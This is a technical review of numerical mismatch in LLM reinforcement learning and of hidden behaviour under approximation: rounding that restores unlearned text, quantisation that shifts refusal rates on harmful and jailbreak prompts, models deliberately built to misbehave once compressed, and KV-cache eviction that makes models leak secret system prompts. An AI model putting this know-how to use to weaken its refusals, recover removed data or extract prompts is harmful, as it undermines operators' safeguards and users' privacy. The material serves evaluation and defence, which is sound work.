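Even with identical weights and formats, two engines may add the same numbers in a different order and round differently. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (Zhong, Ling and colleagues, 2026), a ByteDance study, compared the sampler's and trainer's probabilities for one sentence written by Qwen3-8B. Most were nearly the same, but where the sampler continued "The problem states" with "that", the trainer gave a probability of 56 per cent to a colon and a line break. In a run with Qwen3-1.7B, the average difference was small, but the largest differences in log-probability were close to 1, which means the probabilities differed by a factor of about 2.7.

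The size of such rounding errors depends on the number format. Most runs use BF16, a 16-bit format in which neighbouring values just above 1 are 0.0078 apart. In FP16, also a 16-bit format, they are 0.00098 apart, but FP16 covers a much smaller range of magnitudes.

Some models magnify the differences between sampler and trainer. In a mixture of experts, when two subnetworks have almost equal scores for a token, a rounding error can lead the trainer to use one and the sampler the other. Linear-attention layers also produce differences, because trainers process the text in chunks while samplers update the state token by token. *IsoExec*, Jiang's account of changes to the training system SkyRL, reports differences of up to 0.25 in the output of one such layer.

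Quantising the sampler usually adds much more mismatch, though the amount depends on the model. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Training-Inference Mismatch Can On-Policy Distillation Tolerate?*, measured the KL divergence per token in nats (units based on natural logarithms). For a 7-billion-weight Qwen model trained by DeepSeek to reason, an ordinary 16-bit sampler differed from the trainer by 0.0008. Storing the cache in 8 bits raised the estimated difference to 0.52, but keeping just the first layer's cache, which has unusually large keys, in 16 bits reduced it to 0.0037. In Llama-3.2-3B, using 8-bit weights, activations and cache in every layer gave a difference of only about 0.01.

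Finally, the sampler's weights may be out of date. Many systems let generation run ahead of training so that the trainer doesn't have to wait, and DeepSeek resumes interrupted answers after an update. In Yu and colleagues' runs, weights up to eight versions old added little to the mismatch, with a divergence of 0.0028. The effect depends on how much each update changes the model.

### Evidence that the mismatch causes collapse

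*When Speed Kills Stability* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes four GRPO runs in which Qwen3-14B-Base learned to use tools while reasoning. Each step used 1,024 answers. After a period of steady learning, the gradients suddenly grew very large and the model collapsed. This happened even when the trainer made only one update per batch, so the researchers suspected the engines rather than the learning algorithm. That explanation was plausible, but testing it required a run in which only the engine changed.

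As a control, Zhong and colleagues built VeXact, a sampler that reproduces the trainer's probabilities bit for bit. They used REINFORCE to train Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model with 30 billion weights, on mathematics. With vLLM as the sampler, the model improved until about step 280, and then its reward on the training problems fell from 0.574 to 0.255 and its score on held-out competition problems fell from 0.293 to 0.067. With VeXact, the model kept improving, reaching 0.753 on the training problems and 0.534 on the held-out ones. Since the sampler was the only difference, this is strong evidence that numerical mismatch alone can ruin a run.

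They also tested GRPO, which takes several steps on each batch and limits how far each token's probability may move from its old value. The trainer can compute the old value itself or use the sampler's. For Qwen3-1.7B, the training reward stayed around 0.93 with VeXact. With vLLM and old values from the trainer, it fell from 0.87 to about 0.40 in the first 650 steps, partly recovered, and collapsed to almost zero after step 1,665. With old values from the sampler, still using vLLM, it fell to about 0.4 but no further. VeXact also did better in repeats with two other random seeds.

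The estimated KL divergence between the old and new models is a common warning sign, but it failed in these runs. When the trainer computed the old values, the estimate stayed close to that of the exact run for the first 700 steps, although the reward was already falling. The estimate compares the trainer with an earlier version of itself, so it leaves out the sampler. To detect the mismatch, a developer has to compare the sampler and the trainer on the same tokens.

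### Rounding errors and stale weights

Li, Zhou and Lan (2026), in *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, separate the effect of the engine from that of old weights. If π_old is the distribution that the trainer's engine gives with the sampler's weights, the difference for a token splits exactly into

log π − log μ = (log π − log π_old) + (log π_old − log μ).

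The bracket with π and π_old is the policy lag, which comes from stale weights, and the other bracket is the numerical discrepancy between the engines.

They trained Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-1.7B on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. They ran each configuration three times, for 40 steps of 512 answers. They used four samplers: an ordinary one in BF16; a quantised one with 8-bit weights, activations and cache; a stale one that kept its initial weights throughout; and one that was both quantised and stale. The table gives the final accuracy of Qwen3-0.6B in per cent. With the ordinary sampler, its accuracy rose from 8.2 to 46.5.

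| Correction | Quantised sampler | Stale sampler | Quantised and stale |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Truncated weight for each token | 43.2 | 20.9 | 27.1 |
| Score centring | 46.5 | 12.2 | 18.4 |
| Truncated weights and centring | 46.0 | 32.0 | 30.5 |

Score centring, a method by Marek and Ryabinin, subtracts the average slope that the sampler's choices would produce if all tokens were equally good. In the example with A and B, it would subtract the 0.1. This correction is enough for the quantised sampler, whose discrepancy stayed near 0.02 nats per token throughout training. On long answers the discrepancy added up to 8.9 nats, so the two engines' probabilities for the same answer differed by a factor of about 7,000, yet after centring there was no measurable loss. The size of the mismatch over a whole answer therefore does not reliably indicate how much harm it does.

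Stale sampler weights do more damage because the trainer's updates widen the gap between the two models. Suppose training has lowered the probability of a bad token from 0.2 to 0.02. The sampler still produces it a fifth of the time, so the trainer keeps lowering its probability as though the token were still common. This moves the trainer further from the sampler and makes the next update worse. An importance weight of 0.02 / 0.2 = 0.1 would stop this feedback for that token.

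Importance weights stop working once they vary too much. A standard measure of this is the effective sample size, 1 / E[ρ²], as a share of the batch. If half the tokens have a ratio of 0 and half a ratio of 2, it is one half. For Qwen3-1.7B, it fell below one half at step 11, when the model also began to depart from ordinary training, and accuracy ended at 0.5 per cent. Li and colleagues therefore propose copying the trainer's current parameters to the sampler whenever the effective sample size falls below one half, and combining this with centring and a limit on the lag ratio. The model then reached 51.9 per cent, against 57.6 per cent with the ordinary sampler.

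Their stale sampler is an extreme case, since it received no new weights for 40 steps. They did not test the simpler combination of truncated weights and centring on the 1.7-billion-weight model, though on the smaller model it did as well as their full method (32.0 against 31.7 per cent).

### Weighting the data

Truncated importance sampling needs few changes to a training system. Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025) introduced it to correct the mismatch between sampler and trainer in *On the Rollout-Training Mismatch in Modern RL Systems*. They report that it improved training with 16-bit samplers and kept performance with 8-bit samplers at the level of 16-bit ones. Zhong and colleagues could check such corrections against their exact engine. For Qwen3-1.7B, truncating the token weights and dropping whole answers on which the engines differed too much came close to matching the exact run. But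 they warn that without an exact reference, developers have to choose the thresholds largely by trial and error.

Dropping answers also leaves less data to train on, and a simple threshold on the product of the ratios would drop mostly long answers. One remedy is to threshold the geometric mean of the ratios instead. If every token's ratio is 0.99, the mean is 0.99 whatever the answer's length. According to Liu and colleagues, DeepSeek adopted this form of masking for DeepSeek-V3.2.

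Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) are more sceptical in *Beyond Precision*. Their runs with Qwen3-4B-Base on mathematics collapsed at around step 300. Truncated weights for individual tokens were the only weighting scheme they tried that prevented this. Most of the others delayed the collapse, but the eventual collapse was more complete than without any correction. The result fits poorly with the analysis by Li and Liu, who are also authors of *Beyond Precision*. Their analysis favours truncated weights for whole answers, but it compares worst cases, so it need not predict which method does best in a given run.

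### Making the engines agree

Qi and colleagues proposed in 2025 to replace BF16 with FP16 in both the sampler and the trainer, with almost no loss of speed. Zhong and colleagues cite this work and another group's as evidence that the change makes training more stable. But when Zhang and colleagues tried FP16, their run collapsed much as it had in BF16, and Gu and colleagues report that FP16 weights led to numerical failures in the gradients that did not occur with BF16. The finer rounding of FP16 therefore seems to help in some setups, but not reliably.

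In mixture-of-experts models, routing replay makes the trainer use the same experts that the sampler chose for each token. This removes the largest differences between sampler and trainer but leaves those caused by ordinary rounding.

Bitwise consistency removes those as well. vLLM's *No More Train-Inference Mismatch* describes how engineers checked every operation in vLLM and the training program TorchTitan until the two gave identical probabilities. When they trained Qwen3-1.7B on school-level mathematics for 100 steps, the reward rose faster and higher than with mismatched engines. But the matched engines ran 2.4 times slower, so the mismatched ones could have taken 240 steps in the same time. The comparison doesn't show which would have had the higher reward after equal time.

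Jiang's IsoExec reduces this slowdown. It gives both engines a common list of every choice that affects rounding, such as the order of additions, and checks that they follow it. It also keeps results the same when the trainer and the sampler divide the model among processors differently. An earlier solution for linear-attention layers processed the text token by token in both engines, which made training two to three times slower on mathematics. IsoExec computes the state at the chunk boundaries, then processes the chunks in parallel. With IsoExec, a training step for Qwen3.5-35B-A3B took 1,534 seconds instead of 1,225, or 25 per cent longer.

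Jiang found no meaningful gain in reward from the exact engine over 50 steps, so its benefit for this model is unproven. This doesn't contradict the results of Zhong and colleagues, whose large run with vLLM was still improving at that point. Jiang also values exact agreement between sampler and trainer for finding faults, because it rules out a mismatch between them as the cause of any remaining difference.

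Gu and colleagues object that making the sampler and trainer match exactly typically makes training about twice as slow, though the slowdown with IsoExec is smaller in at least one setup. Yu and colleagues raise the more basic objection that this approach cannot remove a mismatch the developer introduced on purpose. If the sampler runs in 4 bits and the trainer in 16, or the sampler uses older weights than the trainer, their outputs will differ even if both do their additions in the same order.

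### Simulating the sampler's rounding

QaRL reduces the mismatch between sampler and trainer by applying quantisation-aware training (QAT) to reinforcement learning. Its trainer runs the same low-bit multiplications as the sampler on the forward pass, whereas ordinary QAT only simulates the rounding and multiplies in higher precision. After each step, the trainer sends the rounded weights to the sampler, so the sampler does not round them separately.

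Gu and colleagues tested QaRL with 4-bit weights and 16-bit activations. Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base averaged 52.1 on mathematics after ordinary 16-bit training, 45.7 when only the sampler used 4-bit weights, and 51.2 with QaRL. For Qwen3-8B-Base, the scores were 51.8, 43.9 and 48.9, in the same order. On the larger model, training was 1.3 times as fast with QaRL as with 16-bit training, and 1.4 times as fast when only the sampler used 4-bit weights.

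The scores don't isolate the effect of matched rounding, because the QaRL runs also used a different learning rule. Quantised models sometimes produced repetitive or garbled text in long answers. The tokens in such text have low probabilities, so small changes in them produce large ratios. A rise from 0.77 to 0.80 is a ratio of 1.04, but a rise from 0.02 to 0.05 is a ratio of 2.5. The new rule limits these ratios for poor answers and treats each answer as a whole. When Gu and colleagues kept the matched rounding but used an older rule, training was unstable. Some of the 5.5 points that QaRL gained over the quantised sampler on the larger model may therefore be due to the rule. The engines still differ slightly, so QaRL needs importance weights to correct for the remaining difference.

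### Taking smaller steps

Zhang and colleagues argue that the mismatch is a problem of optimisation as well as arithmetic. In their runs, the difference between the sampler and the trainer grew as the gradient became noisier, and a learning rate ten times lower kept that difference small for much longer. They suggest that training moves the weights into regions where the same rounding errors have larger effects, although they did not test this directly.

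They lower the learning rate later in training, because a low rate from the start would waste the early steps. In both models they studied, the average answer suddenly grew from about 1,000 tokens to between 3,000 and 4,000. They multiply the step at which this happens by about 1.8 and halve the learning rate each time that many steps pass, until it reaches a tenth of its initial value. For Qwen3-4B-Base, the answers lengthened around step 110. Halving the rate every 125 or 204 steps prevented the collapse, but halving it every 250 steps only delayed it. The schedule also stabilised the FP16 run and one in which masked weights had failed.

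The rule adds no computation, but its factor of 1.8 comes from experiments on just two related models, and it gives no guidance if answers lengthen gradually. It may also help less when the sampler is stale. In Li and colleagues' experiments with a stale sampler, halving the learning rate made training follow the same course at half the speed, so the model gained nothing for a given amount of learning. Zhang and colleagues updated their sampler at every step, which may explain why a lower learning rate helped more in their experiments.

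The two groups also disagree about whether the numerical discrepancy grows during training. Li and colleagues found it nearly constant over 40 steps, while Zhang and colleagues saw it grow as training approached collapse at around step 300. Both may be right, since the shorter runs ended long before that stage. In any case, optimisation is not the whole explanation, because Zhong and colleagues stabilised their runs by replacing the sampler, without a new schedule.

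### Which policy should improve

Importance weights make the update correct for the trainer's distribution, π. Users, however, get their answers from a serving engine. In July 2026 Jing Liang and colleagues argued, in their work on MIPI, that training should improve the policy that is served. The difference shows in the formulas. The slope of the served model's average reward is

E[R(y) ∇ log μ(y)], with y drawn from μ.

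For this purpose, the sampler's answers come from the right distribution, so they need no importance weight. The trainer doesn't have the gradient of log μ, so it uses the gradient of log π instead. The two gradients can differ. For instance, when the server rounds its weights, a small update can change the trainer's model without changing the served one.

Zhong and colleagues provide some evidence that the mismatch between sampler and trainer matters. After updates in the first ten steps of training Qwen3-1.7B, they checked whether the probabilities of earlier tokens had moved in the direction indicated by the advantages. With vLLM, 17.3 per cent had moved the wrong way, but with the exact engine none had. They conclude that updates can exploit peculiarities of the trainer's arithmetic that do not carry over to the sampler. The experiment was small and does not show how much the wrong moves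 reduced reward.

By this standard, QaRL has an advantage over importance weighting because its trainer computes the loss with rounded weights. This helps users only if the operator serves the model with the same rounding. The sampler used in training may also differ from the public service in its cache format or its handling of long prompts. DeepSeek's simulation of decoder replay during post-training addresses such a mismatch, which would remain even if the sampler and trainer agreed.

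### Distillation from a teacher

On-policy distillation also trains a model on its own answers, but a fixed teacher scores every token. Yu and colleagues define the advantage of a token as

log p_teacher − log p_student,

where the trainer computes the student's probability. If the student already matches the teacher, the advantage is zero for every token, whichever engine wrote the text. In the example with A and B, a teacher that gives each token 0.5 would produce no drift, although the sampler still prefers A.

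Yu and colleagues trained the 7-billion-weight model for 200 steps with samplers that were quantised, out of date or disturbed with random noise. They counted a run as failed if the student's final divergence from the teacher was at least 20 per cent higher than with the ordinary sampler and the difference was statistically clear. No run failed at mismatches up to 0.184 nats per token, more than 200 times the ordinary sampler's mismatch. Two runs with random noise and a mismatch of about 0.39 failed, with a final divergence 23 per cent higher. Quantising every layer gave a mismatch of 0.56 to 0.68, raised the final divergence by 54 to 60 per cent and lowered accuracy by 3 to 5 points.

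Uncorrected reinforcement learning was far more fragile than distillation. Of three samplers that distillation tolerated, REINFORCE failed with all three and GRPO with two. REINFORCE failed at about 12 times the ordinary mismatch and GRPO at about 60 times. In the worst case, accuracy fell by 63 points. Score centring prevented the failures that Yu and colleagues tested it on, but neither centring nor truncated weights improved distillation.

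One reason is that both methods correct individual tokens, while much of the remaining error comes from the sampler's choice of earlier text. Between a noise level that passed and one that failed, this part of the error grew by a factor of 5.3, while the error in individual tokens grew by a factor of 2.1. Weighting whole answers could in principle correct it. But Yu and colleagues estimate that even at their lowest noise level, it would take about 10²⁷ answers to get as much information as one exact sample provides.

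Because of this tolerance, combining an 8-bit sampler with weights up to eight versions old produced the same quality 1.62 times faster. Yu and colleagues avoid a full training run for each new sampler by estimating its mismatch from a few answers, which took 24 minutes for six samplers. The estimate correctly predicted all eight outcomes for which they had fixed a decision in advance. But none of those cases was close to the limit, and one of the failed noise runs had a mismatch below their initial limit of 0.41.

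### Longer runs and larger models

Many of these tests ended before the step at which other runs collapsed. Li and colleagues' test ran for 40 steps, Jiang's for 50 and vLLM's for 100. In the longer studies, failures began at around step 300, and the final collapse under GRPO came after step 1,600. Yu and colleagues' 200 steps may also be too few to find the limit for distillation. As the student approached the teacher, the error due to the mismatch shrank more slowly than the useful part of the update, and at a middle noise level the ratio of error to update rose from 0.93 to 1.88. A sampler that is safe for 200 steps may therefore not be safe for 2,000.

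Answers in the small experiments were also short. Li and colleagues limited them to 377 tokens, compared with 20,480 in Zhong and colleagues' largest run. At 0.02 nats per token, the discrepancy over a 20,480-token answer would be about 400 nats rather than 8.9. Nobody has shown that centring still works for answers that long.

Even among small models, the best correction changes with size. With a stale sampler, truncated weights beat centring on Qwen3-0.6B (20.9 per cent to 12.2) but lost to it on Qwen3-1.7B (0.5 per cent to 15.9). On Qwen3-8B, centring alone again did badly, ending 89 times as far from ordinary training as two ordinary runs are from each other. Centring with weights stayed within about three times the distance between two ordinary runs.

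There is little published evidence on very large models. Jiang cites a run by the company Fireworks with the model GLM-5.2, in which a mismatch of about 0.013 led the trainer to discard roughly 45 per cent of the tokens, and the reward collapsed around step 20. A version with exactly matching engines remained stable. This suggests that the basic problem also occurs in large models, but the account is second-hand and covers only one comparison.

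Numerical limits transfer least well from one setup to another. Yu and colleagues also trained a 1.5-billion-weight student with 8-bit rounding in every layer, which gave a mismatch of 0.36 to 0.39. Its final divergence from the teacher was more than five times that of the ordinary run, whereas noise of about the same size had raised the larger student's divergence by only 23 per cent. The model and the kind of mismatch both differed, so the comparison does not show which was responsible. Still, a developer who had applied the larger model's results to the smaller one would have badly underestimated the damage.

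## Tests of behaviour that appears only under approximation

Hidden behaviour is behaviour that appears in the served computation but not in the tested one. For example, a developer might find that a 16-bit model never gives out a customer's address, while the 4-bit copy people run on their laptops does.

Most known cases are accidents that went unnoticed because the tests ran on another version of the model. Researchers have also deliberately built models that look harmless at full precision but misbehave once compressed. Testing the served version can reveal either kind, although deliberate misbehaviour may appear only on requests that standard tests don't include.

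### Unlearning that rounding reverses

The clearest accidental case comes from unlearning, which is further training meant to remove particular content, such as copyrighted text or personal data, from a finished model. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, first showed that rounding the model's weights afterwards can bring the content back.

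The experiments covered two unlearning methods. Gradient ascent raises the model's loss on the text it should forget, and negative preference optimisation (NPO) treats that text as a rejected answer. Each method was run alone and with one of two safeguards for the model's other knowledge. One safeguard continues ordinary training on text the model should remember. The other adds a KL penalty that keeps the model's predictions on that text close to those of the original model.

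The table gives results for the Harry Potter novels. The recitation score measures how closely the model continues a passage word for word. The last two columns show how well it answers questions about related material that it should still know.

| Model | Recitation, full precision | Recitation, 8 bits | Recitation, 4 bits | Kept knowledge, full precision | Kept knowledge, 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
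| Original | 99.8 | 99.0 | 85.3 | 66.9 | 50.5 |
| Trained without the novels | 14.3 | – | 13.6 | 74.5 | 62.0 |
| Gradient ascent alone | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Gradient ascent, continued training | 0.0 | 0.8 | 17.9 | 44.2 | 51.9 |
| Gradient ascent, KL penalty | 13.0 | 12.4 | 75.6 | 33.7 | 51.3 |
| NPO alone | 0.0 | 0.0 | 7.0 | 0.0 | 17.8 |
| NPO, continued training | 0.4 | 0.9 | 66.0 | 58.6 | 53.2 |
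| NPO, KL penalty | 12.4 | 11.7 | 70.9 | 35.1 | 50.4 |

Across the novels and a set of BBC news articles, the models with a safeguard kept an average of 21 per cent of the unwanted knowledge at full precision and 83 per cent at 4 bits. The 4-bit percentages appear to use the rounded original model as the baseline. For example, Zhang and colleagues give 89 per cent for gradient ascent with the KL penalty, which is 75.6 / 85.3.

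The model trained without the novels is the most useful control. Rounding left its recitation score almost unchanged, so rounding does not create this knowledge, and the unlearned models must still have contained it. After rounding, most of the unlearned models also answered questions about the material they were supposed to keep more accurately, which would be surprising if rounding only damaged them. With the KL penalty, both scores ended up near those of the rounded original, as if most of the unlearning had never happened. The unlearning from gradient ascent alone survived rounding, but only because it had destroyed the model's ability to answer anything.

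Two post-hoc methods that choose the rounding more carefully, GPTQ and AWQ, did not help. On the news articles, the model trained with gradient ascent and the KL penalty had a recitation score of 33.8 after plain rounding, 33.2 after GPTQ and 33.7 after AWQ. Both methods are designed to preserve the model's behaviour on general text, so neither specifically preserves the forgetting.

### How a small edit disappears

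Unlearning usually changes the weights very little, because larger changes damage the rest of the model. The benchmark that Zhang and colleagues used uses a peak learning rate of 0.00001, compared with 0.0003 in the original training of Llama 3 8B.

If unlearning moves a weight from 0.234 to 0.238 and the server rounds to steps of 0.1, both values become 0.2 and the edit is lost. An 8-bit grid over the same range has steps a sixteenth as wide, or 0.00625. It rounds 0.234 to 0.23125 and 0.238 to 0.2375, so the edit is kept. This fits the table, where 8-bit rounding restored almost none of the unlearned material.

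The example describes most weights, but not all. If the weights lie evenly between the rounding thresholds, an edit of 0.004 pushes 4 per cent of them across a threshold, and each of those moves by a full 0.1. The average change is still 0.004, but it is concentrated in one weight out of 25, so the forgetting fails if it depended on small shifts in every weight. *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction* (2026) supports this account, tracing the failure to directions in which the loss on the forgotten text curves sharply, so that even a small disturbance undoes the forgetting.

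### Making the forgetting last

Zhang and colleagues tried learning rates 5 to 20 times higher, and updated only the parts of the model with the largest gradients on the text to be forgotten. The recitation score at 4 bits fell from 66.0 to 0.0 for NPO with continued training. It fell from 75.6 to 16.4 for gradient ascent with the KL penalty, but the score for kept knowledge also fell, from 51.3 to 35.5. In a third case, the model's scores on separate tests of truthfulness and factual knowledge dropped to almost zero.

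In *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation*, Abitante, Pasquali and colleagues (2026) also found that ordinary unlearning makes changes too small to survive 4-bit rounding. They instead freeze the model and concentrate the unlearning in adapters, so that the changes are large enough to survive.

Adapters alone may not be enough, though. *DurableUn* (Khan and Sohel, 2026) tested seven unlearning methods with adapters on Llama 3 8B and three datasets. Rounding to 8 bits was harmless, but rounding to 4 bits again restored forgotten content. No method achieved thorough forgetting, a useful model and robustness to rounding at once. When a method was tuned until the forgetting survived, accuracy on the knowledge the model was meant to keep collapsed abruptly.

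Khan and Sohel therefore propose running the unlearning through simulated 4-bit rounding, with the straight-through estimator. The training loss then measures how much of the text the rounded model retains, so edits that rounding removes do not improve it. *Quantization-Robust Unlearning* combines a search for flatter regions of the loss with updates to selected layers, and reports much more robust forgetting at a similar level of usefulness. Both methods aim to make the served model forget the text, whereas ordinary unlearning does not check whether it has.

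### Refusals after rounding

Measurements of whether rounding weakens refusals are much less consistent than those for unlearning, even though developers also add refusals late in training.

In Kharinaev, Moskvoretskii and colleagues' *Investigating the Impact of Quantization Methods on the Safety and Reliability* (2025), five linguists rated answers to 1,067 difficult safety questions. They judged 90.6 per cent of Llama 3.1 8B's answers safe at full precision and 90.8 per cent safe after 4-bit rounding with a method called QUIK, no measurable change. With a 2-bit method, the share of safe answers fell to 78.8 per cent. Unsafe answers rose from 7.4 to 13.5 per cent, and gibberish or repetition rose from 0.7 to 6.3 per cent, so part of the drop occurred because the model no longer worked properly.

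The best 4-bit method also depended on the model. As measured by an automatic judge, QUIK left Llama's safety unchanged, while AWQ lowered it by 3.6 percentage points. For Mistral 7B, QUIK lowered safety by 8.4 points and AWQ by 1.7.

*Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) found much larger losses. It compared 45 rounded versions of six small models with their originals. In nine of them, including seven of the eleven made with AWQ or GPTQ, text quality held up while the refusal rate for harmful requests fell by at least 10 points. In the worst case, a GPTQ version of Llama 3.2 1B, the refusal rate fell by 68 points while the quality score rose by 8.5. An operator who tested safety only if quality had dropped would have approved this version.

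The change in refusal rate again depended on precision. Among versions in GGUF, the file format of llama.cpp, those with 5, 6 or 8 bits and the common 4-bit variant, Q4_K_M, changed the rate by no more than 2.7 points, according to Kadadekar's main judge, a language model. The large losses came from other 4-bit methods and from 2- and 3-bit versions. All the models had about 7 billion weights or fewer, so the results may not carry over to the much larger models that companies serve.

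### Comparing rounding with random changes

These audits don't show whether rounding affects refusals more than other disturbances of the same size would. Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, tested this directly on three models with 3 to 4 billion weights.

Kaya used two settings. In the forced start, the model receives a harmful request and has to continue a reply whose first eight tokens already comply. In the free start, it receives a jailbreak, a prompt written to get around refusals, and begins the reply itself. An 8-bit version, used as a baseline for ordinary variation, changed the judge's label on 3 to 10 per cent of forced-start replies, but in both directions, so the overall rate hardly changed. A single changed answer is therefore not evidence that rounding has weakened a model's refusals.

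Two of the three models shifted at 4 bits, in opposite directions. Qwen2.5-3B continued harmful replies more often after a forced start, and Llama-3.2-3B complied with fewer jailbreaks. Qwen3-4B showed no significant shift in either setting.

Kaya then took the exact rounding errors of the weights and altered them in seven ways. One version reversed the sign of each error. The other six shuffled the errors or replaced them with random numbers of the same overall size. The table gives the change in the rate of compliance with harmful requests, in percentage points.

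| Version | Qwen2.5-3B, forced start | Llama-3.2-3B, free start |
|---|---|---|
| 8-bit | +0.7 | −1.3 |
| Standard 4-bit | +6.2 | −10.3 |
| Rounding error reversed | −3.0 | +3.7 |
| Random errors, average of six | +0.4 | −1.1 |
| MXFP4 | −0.7 | −16.0 |
| AWQ | +4.8 | +1.0 |
| Q4_K_M | −1.2 | +2.5 |

Random errors had almost no effect on average, and reversing the real error reversed the estimated shift. Neither reversed version by itself differs significantly from the original model, but each differs clearly from the standard 4-bit version. The direction of the shift therefore came from the particular rounding error, not from a general tendency of the model to comply more or less whenever its weights are disturbed.

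The shift also grew almost in proportion to the error. With half the real error, Llama-3.2-3B complied 5.8 points less often, although its average loss on harmless replies rose by only 0.005. A developer who monitored the loss would probably not have noticed the shift.

Llama also refused 5.7 points more of the harmless requests phrased like jailbreaks, so its shift was not an improvement in safety. Kaya had not planned this comparison in advance. Qwen's shift may be larger than the table shows. The table's figures come from an automatic judge, whereas the increase was 19.4 points by Kaya's own labels, with a wide margin of error from 6 to 33.

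Kaya and Kadadekar got different results for AWQ versions of Llama-3.2-3B. The refusal rate of Kadadekar's version on harmful requests was 22.7 points lower than the original model's, while that of Kaya's version barely changed. Both results may be correct, because Kadadekar used direct requests and Kaya used jailbreaks, and they converted the model separately. If so, a safety claim needs a more specific description than "the AWQ version of Llama-3.2-3B".

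### Safety training under rounding

A developer can also do safety training on the rounded model, or include safety in the rounding method. *Q-resafe* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) does the first, using the full-precision model's behaviour to build training examples and then adjusting only the weights of the rounded model that matter most for safety. *Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss* (2025) does the second, adding a safety term to the calculation that chooses the rounding, with both weights and activations in 4 bits. Both report that safety recovers with little loss of usefulness.

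Quantisation-aware training (QAT) does not protect refusals by itself. In *Q-resafe*, the unmodified Llama 2 7B fulfilled 0.3 per cent of harmful requests. After training with LLM-QAT on ten harmless examples, the 4-bit version fulfilled 16.9 per cent. When the ten examples were harmful instead, it fulfilled more than 70 per cent.

Most of the increase probably came from the additional training rather than from rounding. The model trained on harmless examples fulfilled 15.1 per cent of harmful requests even at 8 bits, where rounding alone usually has little effect, and such training is known to weaken refusals in unrounded models as well. Giving an unrounded copy the same training would show whether this explanation is correct.

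This confusion may explain a disagreement in the literature. *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (2026) summarises earlier work as showing that QAT tends to harm safety, while the findings for post-hoc rounding are mixed. *Q-resafe* concludes that QAT generally preserves more safety if the training data is harmless, but its results vary by method. On harmless data, LLM-QAT did slightly better than AQLM, a post-hoc method that also involves fine-tuning. QLoRA, which trains adapters on a rounded model, did much worse than either, fulfilling 42.3 per cent of harmful requests. The figure of 42.4 per cent for AWQ is not comparable, because *Q-resafe* measured it with more random sampling, under which the unrounded model already fulfilled 29.8 per cent.

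To measure the effect of matched safety training, a developer would need to use the crossed design that Shen and colleagues used for sparse attention, training the models on safety examples and testing whether they refuse.

### Instructions lost from the cache

Rounding can change a behaviour stored in the weights, and shrinking the cache can remove a rule that the operator wrote into the prompt. Some servers save memory by eviction, which permanently deletes the cached keys and values of tokens that seem unimportant.

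*The Pitfalls of KV Cache Compression* (Chen, Geh and colleagues, 2025) tested five eviction methods on Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 14B. Each prompt contained several instructions, such as answering in a particular language, and a program could check whether the model followed them. As the eviction methods deleted more of the cache, the models stopped following some kinds of instruction long before others. An average over all instructions would show a gradual decline, even though the models were in effect ignoring some of them.

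They then tested the system prompt, the standing instructions that an operator places before every conversation. Each prompt contained an order not to reveal the instructions, followed by a task. With a full cache, the models mostly kept the prompt secret when a user asked for it. As the server deleted more cache entries, the models began to recite the prompt but still carried out the task well. At the highest levels of deletion, the models leaked less, but only because too little of the prompt remained to recite.

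Most methods deleted a larger share of the secrecy order's tokens than of the task's. Suppose that each part has 50 tokens and the server keeps 50 in total. An even split would keep 25 from each. If the method instead keeps 45 from the task and 5 from the order, the model still does the task well but no longer follows the secrecy order. When the order came after the task, performance on the task fell quickly instead, so whether the methods kept an instruction depended partly on its position.

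Deleting tokens evenly is not enough if the method keeps the wrong words. K-Norm, one of the five methods, deleted almost equal shares of both parts and still did badly on both. Chen and colleagues improved the results by marking important words that the server must keep, and by requiring each instruction to lose a similar share of its tokens.

An instruction to keep the prompt secret is a particularly hard case because it matters only when someone asks for the prompt, and the server compresses the prompt before anyone asks. Haverbeck, Posada-Moreno and Amo Alonso (2026) prove in *The risk of KV cache compression* that once attention can pick out individual tokens sharply, no compression method reliably beats random selection unless it uses information about later queries. Marking the important words can work because operators have such information about their own rules.

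Cache compression can also cause failures that don't involve secrecy orders. *Rethinking Key-Value Cache Compression Techniques for Large Language Model Serving* (2025) found individual requests that a model answers correctly with a full cache but badly with a compressed one, even for methods with a small average loss. More accurate methods had fewer such requests, but still had some. Summaries and questions about documents suffered most.

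### Noise or selective loss

These results have two common explanations. The first is that approximation mostly adds noise, which changes a behaviour if the model was already close to behaving differently. The second is that approximation selectively removes the effects of whatever the developer trained last or least, often safety training.

The unlearning results fit selective loss best, since rounding moved the models back towards their earlier state. But unlearning was both the latest change and a very small one, so these experiments don't show whether recency or size matters. Noise could also produce this result if the forgetting is so fragile that any disturbance undoes it. Kaya's control would separate selective loss from noise by replacing the rounding errors with random errors of the same size. If the random errors restore the forgotten text as well as rounding does, the forgetting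 was fragile.

For refusals, rounding seems to push each model in a particular, unintended direction that depends on the model and the rounding method. If rounding simply removed recent safety training, Llama-3.2-3B should have complied more often, but it complied less. Pure noise does not explain the shifts, because scaling or reversing the real rounding error changed them in a regular way.

Whether a shift is random or systematic hardly matters to someone who uses only one version of a model. Kaya's six random versions of Llama shifted by an average of −1.1 points, but the individual shifts ranged from −7.3 to +6.5. Averaging over several versions cancels such shifts, but a company that serves a single version exposes all its users to the same shift.

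There is better evidence that weakly held decisions change first. *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026), a study of a small model that makes decisions in a single pass, measured each decision's margin, its lead over the alternative. The margin before rounding predicted which decisions would flip, with fair to excellent accuracy. Wu and others had earlier proposed, based on 16 language models, that rounding shrinks margins in proportion to their size. *Sirius-Tiamat* instead found that rounding lowered all margins by a similar amount and added noise. In both cases, decisions with small margins were more likely to flip. Small margins and recent training need not go together, since a developer can train a refusal last and still train it thoroughly.

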